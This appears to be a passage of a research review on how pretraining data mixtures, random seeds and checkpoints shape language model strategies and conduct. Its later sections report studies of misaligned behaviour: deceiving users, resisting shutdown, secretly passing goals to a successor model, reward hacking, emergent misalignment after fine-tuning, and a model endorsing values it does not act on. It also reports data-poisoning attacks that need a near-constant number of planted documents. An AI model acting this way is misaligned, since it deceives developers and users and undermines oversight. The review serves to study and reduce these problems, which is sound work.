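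The tasks used a 72-word vocabulary, and the models had at most six layers, so the specific shares and counts are unlikely to carry over to real pretraining. More generally, intermediate mixtures can be harder to forecast than extreme ones.

### Two-peaked outcomes

If some runs succeed and others fail, the distribution of scores across seeds has two peaks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) that such distributions explain many apparent jumps in ability as models grow. They trained models of each size from 200 random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed one cluster of failures and one of successes. The probability of success rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

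The same thing can happen as a source's share grows. In this invented example, a successful run scores 95% and a failed one 5%:

| Share of the source | Probability of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 32% | 5% |
| 15% | 0.45 | 45.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.55 | 54.5% | 95% |
| 25% | 0.70 | 68% | 95% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 86% | 95% |

A graph of typical runs would show a sharp threshold between 15% and 20%, even though nothing special happens there. If a developer trained only one model at each share, then about one time in five the 15% run would succeed and the 20% run would fail, wrongly suggesting that more of the source does harm.

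Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in experiments with real mixtures. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued pretraining on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one cluster of models stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. Since the 80 models started from the same weights in every other layer, fully independent runs might have varied more.

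Across 80 seeds per mixture on the question-formation task, the average score rose from near zero to about 80% when center-embedded sentences reached a 10% share, but individual models at that share scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements were center-embedded, a few models learned the word-order rule.

The clusters remained when loss replaced accuracy as the measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. Across seeds, the distribution of loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak, so it did not show the split.

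Some changes were abrupt even in the full distribution. No two-layer model succeeded at long addition, but a cluster of three-layer models did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a single run per size would have put the threshold too high. In a counting task, the average score fell over a range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

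### Estimating the probability of a switch

With outcomes like these, the sensible thing to forecast is the probability of a switch. The obvious way to estimate it is to repeat a proxy run with different seeds and count the switches. If a fraction p of n runs switch, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.22 for two switches in five runs. The third column of the table gives 95% intervals by Wilson's method, which works better than the standard error for small samples. The last column covers the case where no run switches. If the true probability were higher than the figure given, at least one switch would have appeared 95% of the time.

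| Runs | Switches | Plausible range for the probability | Upper limit if no run switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12% to 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 26% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% | 6% |

Five runs give a developer only a very rough estimate of how likely a mixture is to produce a given strategy. In Dong's experiments, four of five seeds developed induction heads when repeated passages had a share of 0.28. By the same method, the true probability of developing them at that share could be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

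Comparing two mixtures takes even more runs, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the true probability of a specialized strategy is 20% with the old mixture and 40% with the new one. With ten runs on each, the standard error of the difference is 20 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. Halving the standard error takes 40 runs on each mixture.

For the hypothetical plan to double the share of code, 80 runs of a model with 150 million weights would use about 3.6% as much compute as the target run, and 80 runs with one billion weights would use about 1.6 times as much. Precise estimates are therefore practical only for small models. A developer could get by with fewer runs by spreading them over several code shares and fitting one smooth curve to the probability of a switch. This assumes that the probability doesn't change sharply between the tested shares, and the 1%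 effects in the grammar experiments are a reason for caution about that assumption.

It is also unclear how a probability measured on small models changes with model size. With 10% exam questions, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion weights split into two clusters, while those with 1.5 billion all scored around chance or better. Size had the opposite effect on question formation, where three-layer models formed one cluster around 70% and six-layer models split between 100% and 0%. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions became more alike early in training, then moved apart, and later slowly became more alike again. The last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones.

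Rare outcomes are especially easy to miss. Of the 278 models that Yang and Park pretrained on statements about cities, only 15 (5.4%) generalized well after fine-tuning. Someone who trained ten models would have a 57% chance of finding none that generalized well. Choosing the runs with the lowest pretraining loss would hardly have helped, since only two of the best 27 by that measure were among the 15. A simple probe of the models' internal representations did better, ranking seven of the 15 in its top tenth before any fine-tuning.

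A developer can't ensure a good result by reusing a seed that worked before. Yang and Park combined the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with a different data order, or how well its data order would do with different starting weights. Changing the mixture necessarily changes the order of the documents, so starting weights that worked with the old mixture may not work with the new one.

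### Switches within a single run

A model's strategy can also change during training with no change in the mixture, as Wen and colleagues found in the checkpoints of Olmo 3. They call this mode-hopping. Their study covers the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and the Apertus models, another open family, with 8 and 70 billion. In addition to the reversed labels and the sequence test described earlier (sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3), they used four kinds of test in which a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer:

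- Every example has the same answer, such as 83, but the final question has a different one.
- The example claims are obviously true or false, but the final claim is a common misconception or a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.
- A puzzle has an intuitive wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more. The answer is 5 cents, not 10.
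- The prompt lists about a hundred minor facts about a historical figure without naming the person, then asks for the name and for further facts.

Hopping appeared in every kind of test. In the sharpest case, the larger Olmo 3 model fell from 81% to 0% on the sequence test and then recovered, all within 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of its training up to that point. The total variation over those three checkpoints is about 81 percentage points. In the test with the unnamed figure, the same model identified Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time after the first 2 trillion tokens, but its accuracy on the further questions still swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. That test has only five questions per person, so a change on one question can move the score by 20 points.

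The smaller Olmo 3 model was steadier on some tests, but only because it kept using the wrong strategy. It scored near zero throughout training on a letter-counting test where the examples all had the same answer.

Hopping also affected fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it behave worse on unrelated questions. When Wen and colleagues gave different checkpoints this same fine-tuning, some became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

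### Checks against noise

Several of their checks suggest that the hopping is real. The same checkpoints had stable scores on ten ordinary datasets. In every test except the one with unnamed figures, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a failure to follow the answer format can't explain those swings. The swings also remained when they plotted the difference between those probabilities instead of accuracy. Sampling error is far too small to matter in the main example. The sequence test has 494 questions, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points at a score of 81%.

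Another possibility is that the weights jitter during training and each checkpoint records them at a random moment. Wen and colleagues tested this by training a checkpoint for one more step. Its answers hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate. This rules out jitter from one step to the next but not slower drift over the many steps between checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them.

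Their explanation is that general and specialized circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which kind prevails. The documents came in random order, so the domains' shares barely varied between stretches and can hardly have caused the hops. In 20 billion tokens, code's 6.89% share of the Olmo 3 data comes to about 1.4 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, random shuffling would typically change that amount by less than 0.1%. Even the amount of Wikipedia text, with a share of only 0.04%, would typically change by about 1%. If the data caused the hops, the cause was probably the particular documents in each stretch, which a list of planned shares doesn't specify. The small experiment described earlier, in which selected text kept a checkpoint to one strategy, supports the idea that particular documents matter.

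Wen and colleagues also looked for internal measurements that show which strategy a checkpoint uses. Because several theories hold that simpler solutions generalize better, they tried measures of complexity based on the model's internal activity and gradients. For each measure, they picked the layer where it correlated best with generalization. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but picking the best layer in the same way would give about 0.4 even for random numbers. Some measures correlated positively with generalization at one layer and negatively at another. These results leave developers without a quick internal check, but they don't refute the trade-off between loss and complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues test with a different measure.

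A model's behavior on one test is a weak guide to its behavior on another. Across checkpoints, reversed-label scores on two standard sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between reviews and questions about topics, such as business or science, was near zero. Correlations were higher in larger models and strong between paraphrased versions of the same reviews. A forecast about reversed labels on film reviews should therefore not serve as a forecast about reversed labels in general.

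Baherwani and colleagues found that in their Pythia models, a skill such as continuing a repeated sequence did not disappear once it had emerged. This appears to contradict the Olmo 3 finding, but the two are compatible, because continuing the pattern was the only sensible response in the Pythia task, whereas in the Olmo 3 tests it conflicted with the right answer. A model could keep both skills throughout training and change only which one it uses when they conflict. The Pythia models were also much smaller, with at most 410 million weights.

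### The base rate for a switch

These results show that when a developer changes the mixture and sees a new strategy, the new mixture may not be the cause. Suppose their current model follows reversed labels, as do 80% of runs on the old mixture. Retraining on the same mixture with a new seed would produce a specialized model 20% of the time. Any forecasting method has to beat a constant forecast of this 20% base rate.

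Suppose a developer thinks the new mixture is equally likely to raise the probability of specialization from 20% to 50% or to have no effect. One run on the new mixture then comes out specialized. This result is 2.5 times as likely if the mixture matters, so the developer should now be about 71% confident that it does. A single run can confirm that a switch happened, but it provides only modest evidence that the mixture caused it.

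To measure the base rate, the developer needs repeated proxy runs on the old mixture as well as the new one. Saved checkpoints from the old target run can provide part of this information with little extra compute. If the model used the specialized strategy at 8 of the last 40 checkpoints, then stopping at a random one of those checkpoints would have produced a specialized model 20% of the time. But 40 checkpoints from one run are not equivalent to 40 independent runs. Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four seeds, but those seeds only changed the examples in the prompts. Their study therefore measures how much strategies vary within a run, but not how much they would vary if someone trained Olmo 3 again.

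Changing the mixture can also change how much results vary across seeds. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports 72 runs with models of 0.5 to 6.2 billion weights, half trained on web text and half on an even mix of web text and synthetic data (text written by another model). The synthetic data reduced the standard deviation of benchmark scores across seeds by a factor of up to 2.5. A base rate measured only on the old mixture could therefore be too high or too low for the new one.

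### What stays the same from run to run

Much of what a language model learns is far more predictable. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models had three architectures, and each learned from one of two text collections. For each checkpoint, they tried to explain the probabilities it gave to words in ordinary sentences using three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context.

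All the models went through the same phases. At first their predictions depended mostly on how common each word was. Then word frequency mattered less and the preceding words mattered more, and finally both influences leveled off. The timing varied, but different seeds gave almost identical curves. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

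*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and also found that average accuracy and training phases were largely consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had visible spikes in their loss. Individual answers were less consistent, with a Cohen's kappa between seeds of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, that corresponds to two seeds giving the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

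An average can also hide uncertainty about a particular effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares models trained with and without a short preliminary stage on artificial sequences. Across three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, the benchmark average without this stage varied by only 0.5 points, but the stage's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A single seed could therefore have given the wrong sign.

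The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different behaviors:

| Study | Behavior | Models | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Forming questions and changing tense in artificial English | 4 or 6 layers | Seed, shares of sentence types, variety of structures |
| Zhao and colleagues | Addition, counting, forming questions, exam questions | Up to 1.5 billion weights | Seed, model size, shares |
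| Wen and colleagues | Prompts where a pattern conflicts with the right answer; effects of fine-tuning | 7 to 70 billion weights | Checkpoint, model |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Benchmark answers, linguistic representations | 14 to 410 million weights | Seed, model size, checkpoint |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Probabilities of words in ordinary sentences | 14 million to 12 billion weights | Seed, architecture, text collection, model size, checkpoint |

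Prompts that force a conflict between strategies are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model's average predictions can develop the same way in every run while its responses to those prompts differ between runs. The three simple quantities also explained less of the variation as training went on, especially in the largest models, where they still explained at least half. The unexplained variation could include large differences in strategy.

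The 72 runs with synthetic data come closest to the experiment a forecaster needs, because they cover two mixtures and nine seed combinations at each of four sizes, but they were scored only on benchmarks. Testing models from such a grid on the reversed film reviews would give a first direct estimate of how often changing the mixture switches a model's strategy, compared with how often changing the seed does.

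## How pretraining data changes a model's values and conduct

The reversed film reviews test how a model reads a prompt, but developers also want to know whether it will deceive its users or resist a shutdown when it has the chance. Researchers call such behavior misaligned because it conflicts with what developers intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining mixture and measured the effect on misaligned behavior. They suspected that a model learns from its training text how AI systems behave, and acts the same way when its prompt identifies it as an AI system.

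### Text about AI systems

They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that adds longer and higher-quality documents. The four main models differed in what they saw about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on whatever the web contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, a list of words and phrases flagged text that might be about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and documents drawn at random from the rest replaced it.
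- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.
- The alignment model had the same amount of synthetic text, but about AIs that behave well in similar situations.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, and none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook.

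They repeated the test after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. All four models had the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

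| Model | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Alignment | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Before post-training, the good examples lowered the misalignment rate about as much on the textbook questions as on the questions they covered, while the bad examples raised it only on the questions they covered. The good examples therefore seem to have taught the model something more general. However, the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalization, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

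*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports a related effect from preliminary experiments at Anthropic. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the intended task. Training on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often.

### Controls, costs and timing

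Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight versions, combining four wordings with two answer orders. The standard errors across versions were at most about two percentage points. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

These checks don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, because each mixture was trained on only once. Chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point fall, but it could explain the six-point rise. The filtered model's results are also hard to interpret. The word list caught many ordinary technical documents, and repeats of other documents replaced the removed text, so filtering changed how often documents were repeated as well as the subject matter.

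The good examples lowered some benchmark scores. After post-training, the average score across seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the alignment model. Both scored 62% on instruction following, but accuracy on a test of physical common sense was 66% for the unfiltered model and 55% for the alignment model. Each mixture had only one training run, so some of this difference may be chance too.

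Other versions of the models saw the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions, before and after post-training:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of the whole run | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2%, then 9.3% | 50.8%, then 20.9% |
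| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 6.0%, then 13.8% | 67.2%, then 42.3% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 0.9%, then 9.4% | 73.5%, then 42.6% |

Before post-training, documents seen late in the run had a larger effect than 11 times as many spread throughout it. After post-training, the model that had seen the bad examples throughout the run misbehaved less than the unfiltered model (20.9% compared with 33.5%), while the models that had seen them late misbehaved more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. Whatever the reason, a forecast based only on each kind of document's share of the whole run could get the direction of the effect wrong.

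The kind of document also mattered. Another experiment used public-domain fiction rewritten to include friendly AIs, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories contained more tokens than the synthetic documents about difficult choices but reduced misalignment much less. "Positive text about AI" is therefore too broad a category for a useful forecast.

### Why two shares cannot locate a threshold

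The main comparison includes only two doses of good examples, 0% and 1%, so any number of curves could fit the results. The table compares three invented curves that all match the measured rates, rounded to 45% and 9%.

| Added share | Straight line | Sudden drop at 0.05% | Sudden drop at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 9% | 45% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

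A developer who wanted to halve the share of synthetic text, perhaps to recover some benchmark performance, could expect a misalignment rate of 9%, 27% or 45%, depending on how the rate changes with that share. The experiment doesn't show which is right. Tice and colleagues found that misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that much less synthetic text might have been enough, but finding out requires training models with several different shares of it.

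### Several doses of toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about one billion weights on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each share. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so a loss of clean text can't explain the results.

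Before post-training, models with more toxic data generally produced more toxic text. At a share of 10%, the average toxicity score on a set of prompts called ToxiGen was 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for clean data alone. The pattern changed after fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers:

| 4chan's share | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
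| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The least toxic assistants came from models whose pretraining data was 10% to 15% toxic. Testing only 0% and 20% would have missed this, because a straight line between those two results gives a ToxiGen score of 34 at 10%. Li and colleagues found a clearer separation between toxic and harmless text in the internal activity of models trained on toxic data, which may make toxic behavior easier to remove. The scores show no abrupt threshold, although one below 5% could have gone unnoticed.

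Filtering has a similar drawback. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but worse at recognizing it. Surprisingly, filtering for general quality made the model produce more toxic text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They varied when the mixture began to include harmful material rewritten by a language model to explain its dangers, along with examples of refusals. Some models trained on this material from the start, while others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, or for the whole run. Before post-training, the models that never trained on this material were the most likely to complete harmful requests. Those that started on it at 20% or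 60% were the least likely, even though they trained on less of it than the models that started immediately. However, starting immediately worked best when the models generated text with a method that avoids continuations the model associates with harm.

### The dose of bad examples in fine-tuning

More studies have varied the dose in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Most of them concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as the insecure code mentioned earlier, affects a model's answers to unrelated questions. The thresholds they found don't carry over to pretraining, because fine-tuning applies a few thousand examples to a finished model.

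Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. In each set, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples were correct, and they repeated each combination with three seeds. For finance, health and law, the models' wider conduct became noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. For code, it didn't become worse at any proportion tested. These thresholds are rough at best, because the paper contradicts itself about small amounts of bad data. Its results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% bad data as insignificant, while its discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs.

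Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the data contains no malicious content. *Position* (2026) describes two such cases, in which models were fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences or on scatological ones. Of their coherent answers to general questions, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, close to the 4.0% that an earlier study found after fine-tuning on deliberately misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the data, including response length. The share of bad examples is therefore a weak predictor of misalignment on its own, and measuring how a model responds internally to the examples might work better.

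A much smaller amount of data had a large effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

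The difference between 75% and 2% probably comes from the other examples. In the GPT-4o experiments, every correct example was evidence against the bad behavior. In the shipping experiment, the other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so every fine-tuning example that could distinguish the motives favored low cost. It therefore makes sense to calculate the dose only among examples on which the rival behaviors differ.

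By the same reasoning, 1% understates the dose in the alignment pretraining study. The filter flagged 46.5 billion tokens of web text as possibly about AI, so the 5 billion synthetic tokens in the first stage of training were about a tenth of the text on that subject. The true share was probably higher, because the filter was deliberately broad.

### Share or absolute count

For some behaviors, the number of relevant documents may predict a change better than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied attackers who plant documents in the pretraining data to make a model misbehave. Attackers needed nearly the same number of documents for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean text.

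This matters for any forecast that extrapolates from a short run. Suppose a behavior appears in a proxy run of 10 billion tokens once a source makes up 0.1% of the data, or 10 million tokens, and the target run has one trillion tokens.

| If the behavior depends on | Tokens needed in the target run | Share needed in the target run |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| Count | 10 million | 0.001% |

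A developer who assumed that a source's effect depends on its share of the pretraining data would consider a source at 0.01% safe. But if the effect depends on absolute count, that source is already at ten times the threshold.

The finding seems to conflict with the biography experiments, in which recall depended on how common the facts were relative to other text, but model size may explain the difference. In those experiments, the frequency a fact needed to be recalled fell as models grew. The measured exponent implies a drop by a factor of about 35 between models of 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models might likewise need a smaller share of planted documents, and if training data grow along with model size, the number of documents needed could stay roughly constant. To test whether the number of planted documents or their share of the data better predicts the behavior, a developer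 could keep the model size and the number of documents fixed and train on four times as much other text. If the behavior still appears, the number is the better predictor.

A type of data may have different effects even when its share of the mix stays the same. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to corrupted text depends on its size and how far training has progressed, though the experiments measured prediction error, not conduct.

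Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. In models with at least 12 billion parameters, more midtraining generally strengthened the intended motive, as long as no fine-tuning examples contradicted it. A model with 4 billion parameters was too small to respond to any of the three amounts tested, which went up to 50 million tokens, so proxy runs at that size would have been misleading.

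### What survives post-training

Post-training reduced but did not remove the differences between Tice and colleagues' four models. The differences also remained after a further 728 million tokens of ordinary training on code and multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice caused emergent misalignment in all four models, and the alignment model was no more resistant than the others.

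In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) show that the benefits of early data may not show at first. In their main experiment, they mixed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a set of texts about music into the pretraining data of small models. The set ranged from 30 to 300 million tokens and pretraining used about 10 billion, so the nonzero amounts were roughly 0.1% to 3% of the pretraining data. They then trained each model on the music texts until it stopped improving. At that point, the amount of early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

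They also tested a fixed budget, in which each music text appeared once, either early or late. With this budget, more early exposure gave a higher loss right after post-training but still improved retention. These results are about loss, and conduct may not follow the same pattern. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cite earlier evidence that behavior from pretraining is harder to remove than behavior from fine-tuning.

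The evidence is less encouraging for reinforcement learning, which the alignment pretraining study did not include in its post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies of it on about 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from that study. It then trained the copies to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on the good documents still behaved better, though the gap was smaller.

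On most chat tests, the two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither kind of document. On agentic tests, all three had similar averages. OpenAI tentatively suggests that this may be because training on text about misalignment of either kind helps a model learn good behavior later.

The effects of training on other documents may last longer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used documents about the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, training on them improved conduct on new agent tests, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. Such documents can also change what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they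 had earlier trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

In the shipping world, the effect of charter documents depended heavily on the post-training method. With examples that fit both motives, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A forecast of conduct therefore has to specify the planned post-training as well as the pretraining mixture.

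It also needs a test of what the model does, because the model's stated values can be misleading. After the 164 conflicting examples, the shipping model usually chose the cheapest crew, yet in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed the charter.

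## Examining planned data with a model that already exists

Some researchers have studied how pretraining data affects behavior by training a new model on each data mix. Others have tried to predict the effect of new data from measurements on an existing model, which a developer planning a new mix usually has. Most of this prediction research concerns fine-tuning or training on pairs of better and worse answers. The few prediction experiments that changed the pretraining data used models with at most 15 million parameters.

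### The response to a small change in the data

A susceptibility is the rate at which some measured quantity changes as the training data shift toward a new source. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied it to language models. Let q be the present training data, q′ the new source and

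q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

so that h = 0.1 means a tenth of the data comes from the new source. If φ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test set, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over many slightly altered copies of the model, weighted toward copies with lower training loss. The constant nβ sets how strong this weighting is.

Measuring this rate directly would mean retraining on slightly different data. A standard result from statistical physics gives the same number from the current model alone:

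χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is a copy's loss on the new data minus its loss on the present data. The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. To produce the copies, researchers continue training with random noise added to each update and a pull back toward the original weights, and save the weights at intervals.

Suppose this gives four equally good copies:

| Copy | ΔL | Test loss φ |
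|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The copies that do better on the new data also do better on the test, and the covariance is 0.0005. If nβ is 300, the average test loss should fall by 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15 per unit of h. Taking a tenth of the data from the new source should therefore lower the average test loss from 0.70 to 0.685.

The formula works because training on more of the new data gives more weight to the copies that already predict it well. In the theory, the shift multiplies each copy's weight in the average by e^(−nβhΔL). Applying these factors to the four copies gives a test loss of 0.686, very close to the linear estimate.

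### Working backward from the behavior to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this calculation in reverse. They choose a desired change in the model and solve for the change in the data that should produce it:

dh = χ† dμ

The list dμ holds the desired changes in several measured quantities, χ is now a table of each quantity's response to each training example, and dh gives the change in each example's weight. The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired changes. Suppose one more unit of source A lowers a loss by 3 and one more unit of source B lowers it by 1. To lower the loss by 10, the pseudoinverse adds three units of A and one of B, because this combination has the smallest sum of squares of any that lowers the loss by 10.

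Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million weights. Earlier work had found a pattern in the responses that tracked the model's induction heads. They multiplied the influence of the tokens most strongly tied to this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models in each condition. At 0, almost no induction heads formed. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger than in the ordinary models.

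Most of those tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the text, which fits the finding by Aoyama and colleagues that induction heads depend on repeated pairs. But the measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Selecting one of two rules

Their other experiment produced a real change of strategy. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())" is and ")))(" is not. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The missing strings are used to test which strategy a model learned, since a model that checks nesting scores near 100% on them and one that counts scores near 0%.

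Wang and Murfet took three trained models that checked nesting and three that counted, and measured how 1,024 training strings affected each group. The strings that affected the groups most differently were mainly of two kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the string.

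They then replaced many of the incorrect strings in the training data with one kind or the other and trained 100 new models on each version.

| Training data | Average score on the diagnostic test |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models counted. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between the models. This is good evidence that measuring existing models can show which data favor a general strategy.

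The theory behind the choice was less accurate. Wang and Murfet expected each kind of string to make one of the rules more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient, and so less likely to be learned. This held for the "almost nested" strings, but the "almost equal" strings, which were expected to make counting more complex, made both rules simpler, especially nesting. The models still moved in the predicted direction, but for a different reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation, which is plausible, since "almost nested" strings went from rare to about 18% of the data.

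The method would also be hard for a developer to use in practice, because it started from models that already used each rule. It predicted which way the models would move, but not how many would switch.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested something closer to a mixture change. Their transformer learned to generate grids of filled and empty cells in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. The probability set for filling each cell ranged from 35% to 60% across the training grids. Susceptibilities suggested that the sparser grids were better for learning about paths, though this forecast, too, gave only the direction of the effect. Models retrained with more of the sparser grids did learn to produce paths faster.

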